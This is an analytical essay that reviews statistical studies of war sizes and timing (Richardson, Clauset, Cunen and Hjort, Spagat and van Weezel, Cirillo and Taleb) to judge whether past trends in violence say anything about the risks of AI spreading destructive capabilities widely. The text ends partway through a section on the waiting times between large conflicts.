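# What the statistics of war and violence imply about risks from widely distributed destructive AI capabilities

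## The question and the statistics it needs

Since the 1930s, researchers have compiled lists of wars, murders and massacres, counted the dead, and looked for mathematical patterns in the counts. They began this work to understand war, but it now bears on a newer worry about artificial intelligence (AI). AI may give ordinary people abilities that used to take years of training, and a few of those abilities, such as making a dangerous virus, could kill on a scale that only states and armies have managed until now. Is the record of human violence a reason to expect that people will cope when many of them can easily acquire such abilities? Two well-known lines of argument lead to opposite answers.

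The hopeful argument rests on the psychologist Steven Pinker's thesis that violence has declined over the long run. On this view, if people grew less violent while their weapons grew deadlier, more power need not mean more killing. Pinker adds that false alarms also do harm, as when fear of a nonexistent "missile gap" set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s.

The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2017), in *Are We Becoming More Moral Faster Than We're Becoming More Dangerous?*, accepts that violence has declined but doubts the conclusions drawn from it. He argues that Pinker's trends describe the average person with average technology, whereas the danger comes from "the most extreme person with the most extreme technology". His argument is partly arithmetic. If each of N people has a small chance p of destroying the whole group in a year, the chance that somebody does is 1 − (1 − p)^N.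 With p at one in a million, the chance is about 63 per cent for a million people and nearly 100 per cent for ten million. Schneier thinks the destructive reach of the extreme few grows exponentially, but he offers no measurements.

There is also a purely statistical reason for doubt, since the worst events may be so rare and so large that a calm period proves little. Rough estimates in the Cold Takes blog post *Falling everyday violence, bigger wars and atrocities* put deaths from wars and atrocities at 11 per 100,000 people a year in the twelfth century and 98 in the thirteenth, a rise that the twelfth-century average would not have predicted. Genghis Khan's conquests account for 90 per cent of the thirteenth-century figure, though other estimates of his death toll are less than half as high.

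### Who tries, who succeeds, and how much harm follows

Much of the disagreement comes from treating "violence" as one quantity. The harm to expect in a year is a product of three:

expected harm = people who try × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 people a year attempt an attack, 1% of attempts succeed, and each success kills five people. The expected toll is ten deaths a year. If people then became less inclined to violence and only 100 tried each year, but better tools raised the success rate to 10% and the deaths per success to fifty, the expected toll would be 500 deaths a year. That is fifty times higher, even though half as many people attempt attacks.

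Statistics of past violence mostly measure the first factor. Nearly every adult has always been able to kill one other person with a knife or a heavy object, so the murder rate depends mainly on how many people set out to kill, and somewhat on the quality of medical care. The sizes of wars do indicate harm per event, but only for the weapons and armies of their day. Cheaper technology affects the other two factors, which a falling murder rate barely measures.

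The factors also depend on one another. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues that killing on a large scale takes both motive and ability, and that one person rarely has both. He contrasts a disturbed loner, who may want to kill many people but lacks the discipline and skill, with a trained virologist, who has the skill but also a career and a lot to lose. Suppose that in a population of a million, 1,000 people have the motive and 1,000 have the ability. If the two traits are unrelated, about one person has both, and if skilled people are less inclined to kill, probably nobody does. If everyone gained the ability and motives stayed the same, 1,000 people would have both.

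How sharply the danger shifts towards amateurs depends on how many difficult steps an attack requires. *Who Should We Fear More* models a biological attack as a chain of independent steps, all of which the attacker must complete. In this model, the likely culprit is a powerful actor when the chain is long, even though weak actors are far more numerous, but weak actors quickly become the more likely culprits as the chain shortens. In a toy version, an expert completes each step with probability 0.9 and an amateur with probability 0.3, and there are a thousand amateurs for every expert. Over ten steps, an expert is 3^10, or about 59,000, times as likely to finish as an amateur, which more than offsets the amateurs' greater numbers. Over three steps, an expert is only 27 times as likely to finish, so a successful attack is about 37 times as likely to come from an amateur as from an expert.

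Even the number of attempts may depend on technology. Clauset and Gleditsch (2012), in *The Developmental Dynamics of Terrorist Organizations*, studied nearly 400 terrorist groups and found that larger groups attacked more often, though their attacks were no deadlier. They argued that attack frequency depends on labour because people have to conceive, plan and carry out every attack, so "the production of terrorist events cannot be automated". They expected a weaker form of this limit to persist even for cyberattacks. Amodei reports that AI-led cyberattacks have since taken place on a large scale, so past frequencies may be a poor guide to future ones, at least for cyberattacks.

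Amodei writes that the best objection to his worry is that few people would try. A biological attack might infect the attacker, it does not suit the military fantasies of many violent people, and it takes months of careful work, for which most disturbed individuals lack the patience. Amodei considers this weak protection. He thinks attacks probably would not follow as soon as they became widely possible, but he fears the total over millions of people and several years. How much protection there is depends on two numbers: the capable pool, meaning everyone who could carry out a given attack if they tried, and the propensity, meaning the share of that pool who try in a year. Past behaviour is at least some evidence about propensity, but interpreting it properly takes some statistics.

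### The sizes of wars

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was an English physicist and Quaker who drove an ambulance in the First World War and pioneered numerical weather forecasting. From about 1940 until his death, he compiled a list of "deadly quarrels", from single murders to world wars. He graded each by its magnitude, the base-10 logarithm of the number of dead, so a murder with one victim has magnitude 0 and a war with a million dead has magnitude 6. The scale suited poor records because historians who cannot agree on an exact death toll can often agree on it to within a factor of three.

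*Statistics of Deadly Quarrels* (American Scientist, 2002) counts 315 conflicts with at least 300 or so dead in Richardson's list for about 1820 to 1950. The two World Wars killed some 36 million people, about 60 per cent of all deaths from violent quarrels in the period, including murders. Quarrels with one to three victims killed another 9.7 million. The other 313 wars, plus thousands of riots, raids and feuds, account for less than a quarter of the deaths.

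A distribution like this is heavy-tailed: very large events are rare, but far more likely than under a bell curve, so that a few of them can dominate the total. Richardson found that one particular heavy-tailed form, the power law, describes the sizes of wars. As Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, writes it, the probability that a war kills x people is

Pr(x) ∝ x^−α, for all x ≥ x_min

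Here x_min is the smallest size at which the pattern holds, and the exponent α, which must exceed 1, sets how quickly events become rarer as their size increases. A smaller α means a heavier tail. It is often easier to work with the share of wars that reach at least size x, which is (x/x_min)^−(α−1).

In *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019) give Richardson's exponents as about 2.4 for quarrels with up to 1,000 dead and 1.5 for anything larger. With an exponent of 1.5, the share of wars that reach a given size falls by a factor of only 3.2 for each tenfold increase in size. Of all wars with at least 10,000 dead, 32 per cent would reach 100,000, ten per cent a million, and three per cent ten million. With an exponent of 2.4, the share would fall by a factor of 25 for each tenfold increase.

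Low exponents can also make the mean and variance infinite. The mean of a power law is the sum of each value x multiplied by its probability, so its terms are proportional to x^(1−α). When α is 2 or less, that sum grows without limit and the mean is infinite. The variance, the standard measure of spread, depends on the average of x², so its terms are proportional to x^(2−α) and it is infinite when α is 3 or less. Richardson's figure for wars is below both thresholds. So is the estimate of 1.80 in Newman's *Power laws, Pareto distributions and Zipf's law*, which measures wars by battle deaths per 10,000 people in the countries that fought.

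When a distribution has an infinite mean, any sample of wars still has a finite average, but Newman explains that this average is unstable. Across fresh samples it will usually be modest and occasionally enormous, so the figure from one sample is no reliable guide to the next. (Some true average must exist, because no war can kill more people than are alive, but a century or two of data gives a poor estimate of it.) The size of the worst event is unstable too. Among n events, the largest is typically around x_min × n^(1/(α−1)), which for α = 1.5 is proportional to n², so when the number of wars observed doubles, the worst will typically be four times as large.

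Clauset illustrates this with human height. Real heights cluster closely, and by Newman's figures the tallest man on record was less than five times as tall as the shortest. Clauset imagines instead that the heights of Americans follow a power law, and lines everyone up in random order. About 180 million of them are 17 centimetres tall, nearly 60,000 are as tall as the tallest man on record, 10,000 are as tall as a giraffe, and one is as tall as the Empire State Building. A person walking down the line might pass many tiny people and become confident in an estimate of the average, then meet a giant who shows it to be badly wrong. Clauset's numbers are loose, because he also gives this population the real average of 1.7 metres, which is impossible with so many tiny people. If 300 million people's heights followed a power law with α = 2.5 and did average 1.7 metres, half of them would be under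 90 centimetres tall and the tallest would be roughly 250 kilometres tall.

Pinker knows this mathematics, but argues that the few points far out in the tail are too scattered to fit a smooth curve. He concludes that "the math is of little help in calibrating the risk", and that any stated probability of catastrophe mostly reflects the confidence of whoever states it. He has a point that the risk can't be estimated precisely. But the data are too sparse to show either that a disaster is likely or that it has become unlikely, which weakens his own case too.

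### The timing of wars

Richardson's other finding concerns when wars begin. In *The Distribution of Wars in Time* (Richardson, 1944), he took a list of wars by the political scientist Quincy Wright and counted how many started in each year from 1500 to 1931. There were 299 outbreaks in 432 years, or about 0.69 a year. He then calculated how many years would have no outbreak, one outbreak and so on if wars were a Poisson process, in which events arrive at a constant average rate and independently of when the last one came. If events average λ a year, the probability of exactly x events in a year is e^−λ λ^x / x!.

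| Wars beginning in a year | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | More than 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years observed | 223 | 142 | 48 | 15 | 4 | 0 |
| Years expected under the Poisson formula | 216.2 | 149.7 | 51.8 | 12.0 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

The match is close. By Richardson's test, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about three times in ten. He interpreted this to mean that every year holds many occasions on which a war might break out, each with the same small probability. Wars can still have causes, as do deaths of cavalrymen from horse kicks, which follow the same formula.

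Richardson tested his own result over longer periods. The two halves of the period held 143 and 156 outbreaks, so there was no steady drift towards more or fewer wars. But when he divided the 432 years into eight blocks of 54, the counts ranged from 16 (1716 to 1769) to 54 (1824 to 1877). A constant rate would give about 37 per block, with a typical deviation of six. The Poisson law fitted the yearly counts but failed badly at this scale. He warned that a good fit means only that there is no objection so far, and that "a more searching test might still reject it".

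### Reading a quiet spell

With a fixed rate of new wars and a fixed exponent for their sizes, the two laws together describe a stationary process, meaning one whose underlying rules and rates do not change over time. Anyone who projects a past rate of violence into the future assumes something similar. Clauset points out that when α is below 3, even a stationary process can produce long runs of small events that look just like a trend towards peace. Every test of whether the decades since 1945 mark a real change faces this difficulty.

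A claim of real change implies a change point, a date after which different parameters describe the data better than the old ones. Fagan and colleagues describe how a program can search for one. It cuts the time-ordered list of events into segments, scores how badly a single distribution describes each segment, and adds a penalty for every extra cut. It then picks the division with the lowest total. Without the penalty it would cut everywhere, because more segments always fit better. Heavy tails make the search hard, since one giant event can look like the start of a new era. Fagan and colleagues generated lists of 600 artificial events, with an exponent of 2.05 for the first half and 2.55 for the second, and tried a range of standard methods on a thousand such lists. Most of the methods failed to find that there was exactly one change, let alone where it was.

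A statistical test's power is its chance of detecting a real change, and it is low when events are rare. If large wars used to start once every ten years on average and the rate has since halved, we would expect five large wars over the next fifty years at the old rate and two and a half at the new one. By the usual standard, which allows a false alarm at most five per cent of the time, an observer could declare a change only after seeing one large war or none. At the new rate that happens just 29 per cent of the time, so the test would miss the halving 71 per cent of the time. Clauset had data on 95 wars and acknowledges that so small a sample "surely lowers the statistical power of any test". A failure to find a change is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

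Often the event in question has never happened. The rule of three then gives an upper bound on its rate. After n independent trials without the event, the 95 per cent upper bound is about 3/n. This is because an event with probability p in each trial has a (1 − p)^n chance of never occurring, and setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. Suppose 1,000 people spend a year with the means to commit some terrible act and none of them tries. The annual rate of attempts could be zero, or as high as about three per thousand people. At that higher rate, a million people with the means would make about 3,000 attempts a year.

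Extrapolating from a thousand people to a million also assumes that the added people resemble the first thousand. If the first thousand had to train for years and pass a security check, and the rest need only a computer, we can't use the first group's quiet year to bound what the rest will do.

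## Interstate wars from 1823 to 2003: has the risk of a large war fallen?

Since 1945 no great power has fought a direct war against another. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period the long peace, and it is probably the best-known evidence that people can acquire far deadlier weapons without killing more of each other. But Clauset tested whether the lull could have occurred by chance, and several other researchers have analyzed much the same records and reached different conclusions.

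The records come from the Correlates of War project, an academic catalogue of conflicts since 1816. Its list of interstate wars covers fighting between recognised states that caused at least 1,000 battle deaths, meaning deaths directly from combat. The list has 95 wars from 1823 to 2003, the largest of which is the Second World War, with 16,634,907 battle deaths.

### Histories in which nothing changes

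Richardson's two laws fit this longer and better list fairly well. The sizes of the 51 wars, out of 95, with at least 7,061 battle deaths follow a power law with an exponent of 1.53 and a standard error of 0.07. To judge the fit, Clauset generated artificial sets of wars from the fitted curve, and 78 per cent of them matched a power law less closely than the real wars did. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, with gaps of up to 18 years, and these gaps are consistent with wars starting at random at a constant rate.

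He then simulated histories that keep the real starting years of the 95 wars but give each war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes. A war that began in 1950 is as likely as one that began in 1850 to get the death toll of the Second World War. Repeating this many times shows how much the number of large wars in a period can vary by chance. Because the starting years stay fixed, this version tests only whether the sizes changed. Two other versions with more random variation gave similar results.

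A "large" war here is one in the top quarter of the list, with at least 26,625 battle deaths. Clauset's version of the long peace is broader than Gaddis's because it counts large wars anywhere, whoever fought them. The Second World War began in 1939, so it falls before the long peace.

| Period | Large wars begun | Average time per large war |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1913 | 9 | 10 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
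| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

There were ten large wars in about a quarter of a century, then only five in 64 years. Quiet periods like this were common in the simulated histories, 62 per cent of which contained a stretch of 64 years with five or fewer large wars. About 11 per cent contained a stretch as violent as 1914 to 1939. Clauset concludes that fifty or more years with few large wars is "entirely typical" of a process that never changes.

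The 62 per cent is the chance of such a lull at any point in the 181 years, and the chance of one in the last 64 years is much lower. There were 24 large wars in all, and if each had a 64-in-181 chance of falling in the final period, the probability that five or fewer did so is about 10 per cent. Someone who asked about the lull only after noticing it in the data should use the 62 per cent, but someone who had independent reasons to expect a change after the Second World War, such as nuclear weapons or the United Nations, can fairly use the 10 per cent. A probability of 10 per cent does not meet the usual 5 per cent standard for statistical significance, but I would not call the lull typical.

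Most of the contrast in the table comes from the violence of 1914 to 1939. Large wars were only slightly more frequent in the ninety years before 1914 than in the decades after 1940. At the earlier rate, about six large wars would be expected in the later period's 64 years, and five occurred. A return to something like nineteenth-century conditions would therefore explain the counts about as well as a new era of peace.

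### The chance of another war as large as the Second World War

Clauset also used his model to make a forecast. If nothing has changed, he estimates a 43 per cent chance per century of at least one war with as many battle deaths as the Second World War. A simple version of the calculation needs only the fitted curve and the number of wars it covers:

share of tail wars that grow this large = (16,634,907 / 7,061)^−0.53 ≈ 0.016

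tail wars per century = 100 × 51 / 181 ≈ 28

expected number this large per century ≈ 28 × 0.016 ≈ 0.46

chance of at least one = 1 − e^−0.46 ≈ 0.37

(A "tail war" is one above the 7,061 threshold. The last line uses the Poisson formula for zero events.)

The answer is 37 per cent instead of 43 because this version uses a single curve. Clauset resampled the 95 wars many times, fitted a new curve to each resample, and averaged the results. Averaging raises the figure because a slightly heavier tail adds more risk than a slightly lighter one removes. The same four lines give 55 per cent with an exponent of 1.46, one standard error below the best estimate, and 23 per cent with 1.60, one standard error above it. The average of those two is 39 per cent. The rest of the gap between 37 and 43 presumably comes from the threshold and the number of wars above it, which also differ between resamples.

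The range from 23 to 55 per cent is a better guide to the uncertainty than his margin of one percentage point on the 43 per cent figure, which seems to cover only simulation noise. All these figures also assume that the curve continues smoothly out to sizes that only one war on the list has reached.

Eighty years without a war of this size is weak evidence that such wars have become impossible. Clauset puts their average rate at one per 161 years, and the simple calculation gives one per 217. At those rates, the chance of having none from 1946 to the end of 2025 is between 61 and 69 per cent. The absence of such a war should therefore raise the odds that they have become impossible, rather than that nothing has changed, by a factor of only about 1.5. A strong case that they are a thing of the past has to rest mostly on other evidence, such as how deterrence, trade and alliances work.

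Clauset ran the simulations past 2003 to find out how long the peace must last to show that the risk of a large war has fallen. In the simulations, new wars kept arriving at the old average rate, while he assumed that the real world would continue to have one large war every 12.8 years. It would take about another 100 years for 95 per cent of the simulated histories to contain more large wars than the real one, the conventional threshold for significance. Even with no large wars at all after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. He told Nautilus that the wait would be 100 to 140 years, and that a model with information on where states fight, which states fight and why might shorten it.

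In *On the Decline of War* (2018), the economists Michael Spagat and Stijn van Weezel warn against treating this date as a threshold, because evidence that becomes overwhelming after a hundred peaceful years must already be fairly strong after fifty. They count 212 wars of all kinds between 1946 and 2007, none of which killed as large a share of the world's people as the First World War. If the risk of so deadly a war had not changed, a run like that had about a 31 per cent chance. Another 212 wars without one that deadly, perhaps seventy years' worth, would lower the chance to about 10 per cent. The evidence of a decline strengthens gradually as this figure falls, with no sudden change at 5 per cent.

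### Evidence for a change around 1950

Three Norwegian researchers, Céline Cunen, Nils Lid Hjort and Håvard Mokleiv Nygård, took the same 95 wars and the same death counts and did find a change. Cunen and Hjort (2020), in *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources*, describe the method. Instead of counting large wars, the three fitted a curve to wars of every size:

F(z) = [u / (1 + u)]^a, where u = ((z − 1000) / μ)^θ

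F(z) is the share of wars with at most z battle deaths. The parameter μ sets the scale, a adjusts the shape among smaller wars, and θ controls the tail. For very large wars the curve approaches a power law with exponent 1 + θ, so it allows for extreme events as Clauset's model does.

They let all three parameters take one set of values before some date and another set after it, and looked for the date that fitted best. That date was 1950, the year the Korean War began. After the change, the typical war was smaller and the tail was lighter. But the date is very uncertain. Their method produces a confidence curve, which gives for each year the confidence level at which that year still counts as a possible date, and 1939 and 1965 are also likely candidates.

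The same data show a change here and none in the simulations, and part of the reason must be that this method uses all 95 wars, whereas a count of large wars uses only 24. A fall in the typical size of wars is easier to detect than a fall in the frequency of very large ones, because there are more ordinary wars to compare. The evidence that typical wars have become smaller is therefore stronger than the evidence for a lighter tail, and the risk of a catastrophic war depends on the tail. When Spagat and van Weezel fitted a plain power law separately to the interstate wars before and after the end of 1945, they got nearly identical exponents of 1.54 and 1.55.

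At Pinker's suggestion, Cunen and Hjort also tried to date the change using a different kind of evidence. They expected a change in attitudes to war to show up in books, so they tracked how often the word "anti-war" appears in Google's collection of scanned books. The word counts alone give 1962. Combined with the battle deaths, they give 1965, whether or not the words get less weight than the deaths. The word counts only help if the vocabulary and the wars changed at the same time, which is a strong assumption. Cunen and Hjort left out the years before 1914, when the word hardly appears, because they did not think its first spread was the change they were looking for. They warn that combining weak data of this kind with good data can add noise.

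Fagan and colleagues used a segmentation method that can detect any number of breaks without their dates being specified in advance. They applied it to a broader Correlates of War list that includes civil and colonial wars. Spagat and van Weezel report that this analysis gave substantial evidence for a change in 1950, but that 1912 was another strong candidate and perhaps a better one. A break just before the First World War doesn't fit well with the idea that the world learned to avoid large wars in 1945.

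The most recent attempt, *Pi-Change* (Jacobs and Chen, 2026), uses the same kind of search but takes into account when the analyst suspects breaks occurred. It raises the penalty for an extra break in years far from those dates. For the war data, Jacobs and Chen chose 1914 and 1939. The search placed breaks at 1913 and 1946 and dropped several others that it had found without the suspected dates. Jacobs and Chen interpret this as support for a long peace, or at least for an unusually violent period before it.

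I give this result little weight. Besides steering the search towards the world wars, the analysis modelled death counts with a gamma distribution, whose tail is much thinner than a power law's. Under a thin-tailed model, two enormous wars are almost impossible unless the underlying distribution changed, so the program will tend to put them in a separate period. Even if the breaks at 1913 and 1946 are real, they show only that the years between were exceptional, not that the years since 1946 have been more peaceful than the nineteenth century.

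### Why careful analysts disagree

Researchers disagree mostly because they measure wars differently, divide the period at different years and count different wars. Spagat and van Weezel's work is especially useful here because they varied these choices one at a time.

The most important choice in the study was to divide each war's deaths by the world's population when the war began. The two world wars then come to 499 and 781 deaths per 100,000 people, and the next largest, the American Civil War, to 52. For each war size, the study calculates what share of the wars up to 1945 were at least that large, and how likely it is that so few later wars would be if that share had stayed the same. For the American Civil War's size, the probability is 17 per cent, because three of the 362 earlier wars were at least that large and none of the 212 later ones was. Lowering the threshold from 52 to 51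 raises the probability to 47 per cent, because it then includes the last phase of the Chinese Civil War, which began after 1945. With a break in 1945, no test comes close to the 5 per cent standard for statistical significance, though most lean towards a decline.

They write that nothing like their results appears unless they divide by population. Clauset objects to dividing by population at all, because it assumes that every person on Earth adds equally to the violence of every war, so that doubling Canada's population would make a war in Yemen deadlier. And because the world's population has grown so much, almost any steady series will seem to fall when divided by it. The Korean War killed 910,084 people in battle by the Correlates of War count, or about 36 per 100,000 people alive in 1950. The same toll in 2003 would have been about 14 per 100,000. Dividing the number of wars by the number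 of pairs of states that could fight has a similar effect, since 50 states make 1,225 pairs and 190 states make 17,955.

Spagat and van Weezel reply that their measure suits their question, which is how likely an average person is to die in a war. They accept that a falling rate may reflect population growth more than any change in human behaviour, and that their result does not refute Clauset's. Dividing by population is clearly right for measuring a person's own risk. But concluding that governments have become more restrained also requires a reason to think that wars would otherwise have grown in proportion to population, and Clauset finds little evidence that they do. I find the raw counts more informative about the narrower question of whether people handle dangerous weapons better than they used to.

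The date of the break matters almost as much. When Spagat and van Weezel move it from 1945 to 1950, many of their tests become significant at the 5 per cent level and some at the 1 per cent level. The Korean War and the last phase of the Chinese Civil War now fall before the break, and so do all eight of the largest wars relative to population. If about 65 per cent of all the wars began before the break, the probability that the eight largest all did so by chance is 0.65^8, or about 3 per cent. That would be respectable evidence if researchers had a reason, fixed in advance, to choose 1950, but it is weaker if 1950 is one of several dates they tried. Cunen, Hjort and Nygård also arrived at 1950, but they used many of the same wars, so their result is not independent confirmation.

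The choice of war list could also affect the result. Before 1920 the Correlates of War project in effect counted a country as a state only if it had formal diplomatic relations with Britain and France, which excludes, for example, three wars between Britain and Afghanistan. A revised list by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch has 136 interstate wars for 1816 to 2007, while the Correlates of War list has 95. Spagat and van Weezel found that switching lists made no real difference, but that including civil wars did. They think civil wars mattered only because having more wars makes a change easier to detect.

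Civil wars have different causes from interstate wars and are usually smaller. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) compares the 95 interstate wars with 264 civil wars from 1946 to 2008 and reports that the civil wars often last much longer but include fewer very large ones. If civil wars make up a bigger share of all wars now than they once did, the average war would be smaller even if neither kind had changed. But leaving civil wars out removes the American, Russian and Chinese civil wars, which are among the deadliest conflicts of the past two centuries.

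| Analysis | Wars counted | Measure of size | Date of break | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauset | Interstate | Battle deaths | After 1939 | No change detected |
| Cunen and Hjort | Interstate | Battle deaths | Open search | Change, probably in 1950 but perhaps 1939 or 1965 |
| Spagat and van Weezel | All kinds | Deaths per 100,000 people | 1945 | Leans towards a decline, not significant |
| Spagat and van Weezel | All kinds | Deaths per 100,000 people | 1950 | Significant decline for many sizes |
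| Fagan and colleagues | All kinds | Battle deaths | Open search | 1912 and 1950 among the candidates |
| Jacobs and Chen | All kinds | Battle deaths | Search with hints at 1914 and 1939 | Changes in 1913 and 1946 |

### Gaps between conflicts of the same two states

Clauset's forecasts all assume that wars start at random and at a constant average rate. A finding about pairs of states seems at first to contradict this. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023) used a record of armed disputes from 1816 to 2014, which includes threats and shows of force as well as wars, in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*. For each pair of states, they measured the time from the end of one conflict to the start of the next. The 2,369 gaps follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.3, over a range from roughly 250 days to 55 years.

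A constant rate would not produce this pattern, because two states that had been at peace for forty years would then be as likely to clash in the next year as two that had been at peace for four. Under a power law, the chance of a clash in the coming year roughly halves each time the length of the peace doubles.

The pattern disappears, however, for the world as a whole. When Okamoto and colleagues measured the gaps between successive conflicts anywhere in the world, an exponential distribution fitted better than a power law, as expected if conflicts occur at random. The two results are compatible because the worldwide record mixes many separate sequences, so the memory in each hardly shows in the total. In this record, 482 pairs of states clashed at least twice, and the next conflict in the world usually involves a different pair from the last one.

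So the finding leaves the assumption of random arrivals mostly intact. It gives less support to a constant rate over two centuries, because the tests on worldwide gaps treated five eras separately and the average could differ between eras. The exponent for pairs also rose, from 1.18 in the early nineteenth century to about 1.7 after 1947, which would mean shorter gaps and more frequent conflict, unless older disputes went unrecorded. Clauset's own test of timing gave a p-value of 0.13, which is fairly close to rejection. Okamoto and colleagues cite a rule, proposed by Clauset and two co-authors, that rejects at 0.1 or less.

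The pattern also fails to hold in the world wars, when alliances pulled many pairs of states into war at once. This does not affect Clauset's results on the timing of wars, because his list counts each world war as a single event. But it suggests that the size of the largest wars depends on how alliances connect states, and those connections have changed a lot since 1939.

The data on pairs of countries also give some evidence of restraint during the long peace. *Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023), a preprint of the same study, lists 39 gaps between disputes for the United States and Russia. The two countries have therefore had about 40 disputes, none of which became a full-scale war between them. This is better evidence of restraint than a period without disputes would be, but we still can't tell from it how close the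 worst of them came to war.

### What a failure to detect a change leaves open

Clauset detected no change, but his counts do not rule out a large one. Nineteen large wars began in the 117 years before 1940 and five in the 64 years from 1940, so the later rate is about half the earlier one. By a rough calculation that assumes large wars arrive at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.33. The counts are therefore compatible with a fall of more than four-fifths in the frequency of large wars, and also with a rise of a third.

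Clauset acknowledges that his analysis cannot rule out a change, but says that if there was one, "it cannot have been a dramatic shift". On these counts that is too strong, since most people would call a fall of four-fifths dramatic. He goes further in Pacific Standard's *War May Be Closer Than We Think*, where he is quoted as saying that nuclear weapons have "evidently not changed" how often wars start or how large they grow. The test is too weak to justify that certainty.

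Spagat and van Weezel make the same point with a rival hypothesis, that wars with more than five million battle deaths became almost impossible after 1945 while smaller wars continued as before. No war since 1945 has come near five million battle deaths, so the data are as consistent with this hypothesis as with no change at all. The data therefore give no reason to treat "no change" as the default and demand proof only from people who think the risk has fallen.

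If the sizes of wars really have stayed the same, that is surprising, because between 1823 and 2003 armies went from muskets to hydrogen bombs and the world's population grew about sixfold. These changes could have made wars much deadlier, or governments much more careful, but the counts don't clearly show either. Deadlier weapons did not lead to visibly deadlier wars, which is mildly encouraging about the effects of greater destructive power. But the decisions about war were made by governments, which had territory, populations and their own survival to lose, and a private person with a dangerous capability may have none of these at stake.

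Clauset calls the stability "a profound mystery". One possible explanation, quoted from his paper by the University of Colorado Boulder (2018), is that the international system is too large and changeable for any leader or coalition to influence it much in the long run. Another is that opposite trends have cancelled out. Europe became peaceful after 1945 while wars grew more common in parts of Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia, and the global total may have stayed level by coincidence. If so, the forecast of 43 per cent per century is less reliable than it looks, because there is no reason to expect the coincidence to continue.

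## Two thousand years of conflict: how bad wars could get

Clauset's list covers less than two centuries and contains no other war as deadly as the Second World War, so it is a poor basis for judging how much worse a war could be. Cirillo and Taleb (2015) tried to judge this from two thousand years of data in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*. Pasquale Cirillo is a statistician, and Nassim Nicholas Taleb is a former trader known for arguing that people underestimate rare events.

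Their list has 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in AD 60 to the war against Islamic State. They count civilians as well as soldiers, so the Second World War appears with about 73 million deaths instead of the 16.6 million killed in battle. They also include a few mass killings by governments, such as Stalin's and Mao's.

The average death toll of the conflicts on the list is far higher than the typical one. *The Decline of Violent Conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb's less technical account for a Nobel symposium, gives a median of 40,000 deaths and a mean of 1.07 million. Three-quarters of the conflicts killed fewer than 182,000 people each.

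### An impossible average

Cirillo and Taleb used extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with very rare and very large events. One of its theorems concerns the amount by which events exceed a high threshold. For a wide range of distributions, these excesses follow roughly the same family of curves, whatever happens below the threshold. The share of excesses larger than w is

(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ)

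Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets how heavy the tail is. For large w the curve is a power law with exponent α = 1 + 1/ξ, and its mean is infinite when ξ is 1 or more, which is when α is 2 or less. For the 331 conflicts with more than 25,000 deaths, Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at 1.50, with a standard error of 0.12. That makes α about 1.67, which is still well below 2 but higher than Clauset's estimate of 1.53 for battle deaths, so the tail is slightly lighter.

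The mean is infinite only because the fitted curve is not capped at the world's population and gives some probability to wars with ten billion or a hundred billion dead.

Cirillo and Taleb's solution was to stretch the scale on which they measure deaths, fit the curve on the stretched scale, and then convert the results back. They stretch it with the function

φ(Y) = L − H log((H − Y)/(H − L))

Y is the number of deaths, L is the smallest toll under study, H is the world's population (7.2 billion in 2015), and the logarithm is natural. When Y equals L, the function returns L. As Y approaches H, the fraction inside the logarithm approaches zero and its logarithm goes to minus infinity. The stretched scale φ(Y) therefore has no upper limit, as the theory requires.

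The function barely changes the tolls of real wars. It raises the Second World War's toll from 73 million to 73.4 million. It changes much larger tolls more. The toll of a war that killed half of humanity would rise from 3.6 billion to 5 billion, and that of a war that killed 99 per cent would rise from 7.1 billion to 33 billion. The inverse function turns an impossible toll of 33 billion on the fitted curve back into a war that kills 99 per cent of people.

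### The shadow mean

Once the curve is back on the real scale, it has a finite mean. Cirillo and Taleb call this the shadow mean, because it depends on events that the record may not contain. If b = 1/ξ and c = σ/(ξH), the formula is

shadow mean = L + (H − L) × e^c × c^b × Γ(1 − b, c)

where Γ(1 − b, c) is the incomplete gamma function, the integral of t^(−b) e^(−t) from c to infinity.

They applied it to rescaled death tolls, calculated by multiplying each toll's share of the world population at the time by the 2015 population. For conflicts above 145,000 rescaled deaths, they report a shadow mean of 36.9 million, about twice the recorded average of 17.7 million. The shadow mean is 2.9 times the recorded average with a threshold of 50,000, and 1.7 times with a threshold of one million. They conclude that the true mean is at least 1.5 times the recorded one.

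The size of the correction is uncertain. Putting the published values of ξ and σ for the 145,000 threshold into the formula gives a shadow mean of about 30 million, not the reported 36.9 million. Lowering or raising ξ by one standard error changes the result to about 22 million or 42 million. The direction of the correction is more certain, because all of these figures are above the recorded average.

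An example with invented numbers shows why the average death toll calculated from the historical record tends to be too low. Suppose that 999 wars in every thousand kill one million people each and the other one kills a billion. The true average is then about two million deaths per war. But about 74 per cent of possible histories with 300 wars contain no billion-death war, and a historian in any of them would calculate an average of one million. In the other 26 per cent, the calculated average would be more than four million. These errors cancel out across all possible histories, but historians can observe only one, and its average is probably too low.

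Survivorship bias makes this problem worse. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a nuclear war in 1960 would have prevented anyone from having this discussion, so the histories researchers can study are milder, on average, than the full range of histories that could have happened.

### Waiting times and the absence of a trend

Cirillo and Taleb also measured the gaps between very large conflicts.

| Deaths in the conflict | Average gap, recorded deaths | Average gap, rescaled deaths |
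|---|---|---|
| At least 1 million | 34 years | 13 years |
| At least 5 million | 93 years | 35 years |
| At least 10 million | 133 years | 52 years |
| At least 20 million | 247 years | 73 years |
| At least 50 million | 346 years | 104 years |

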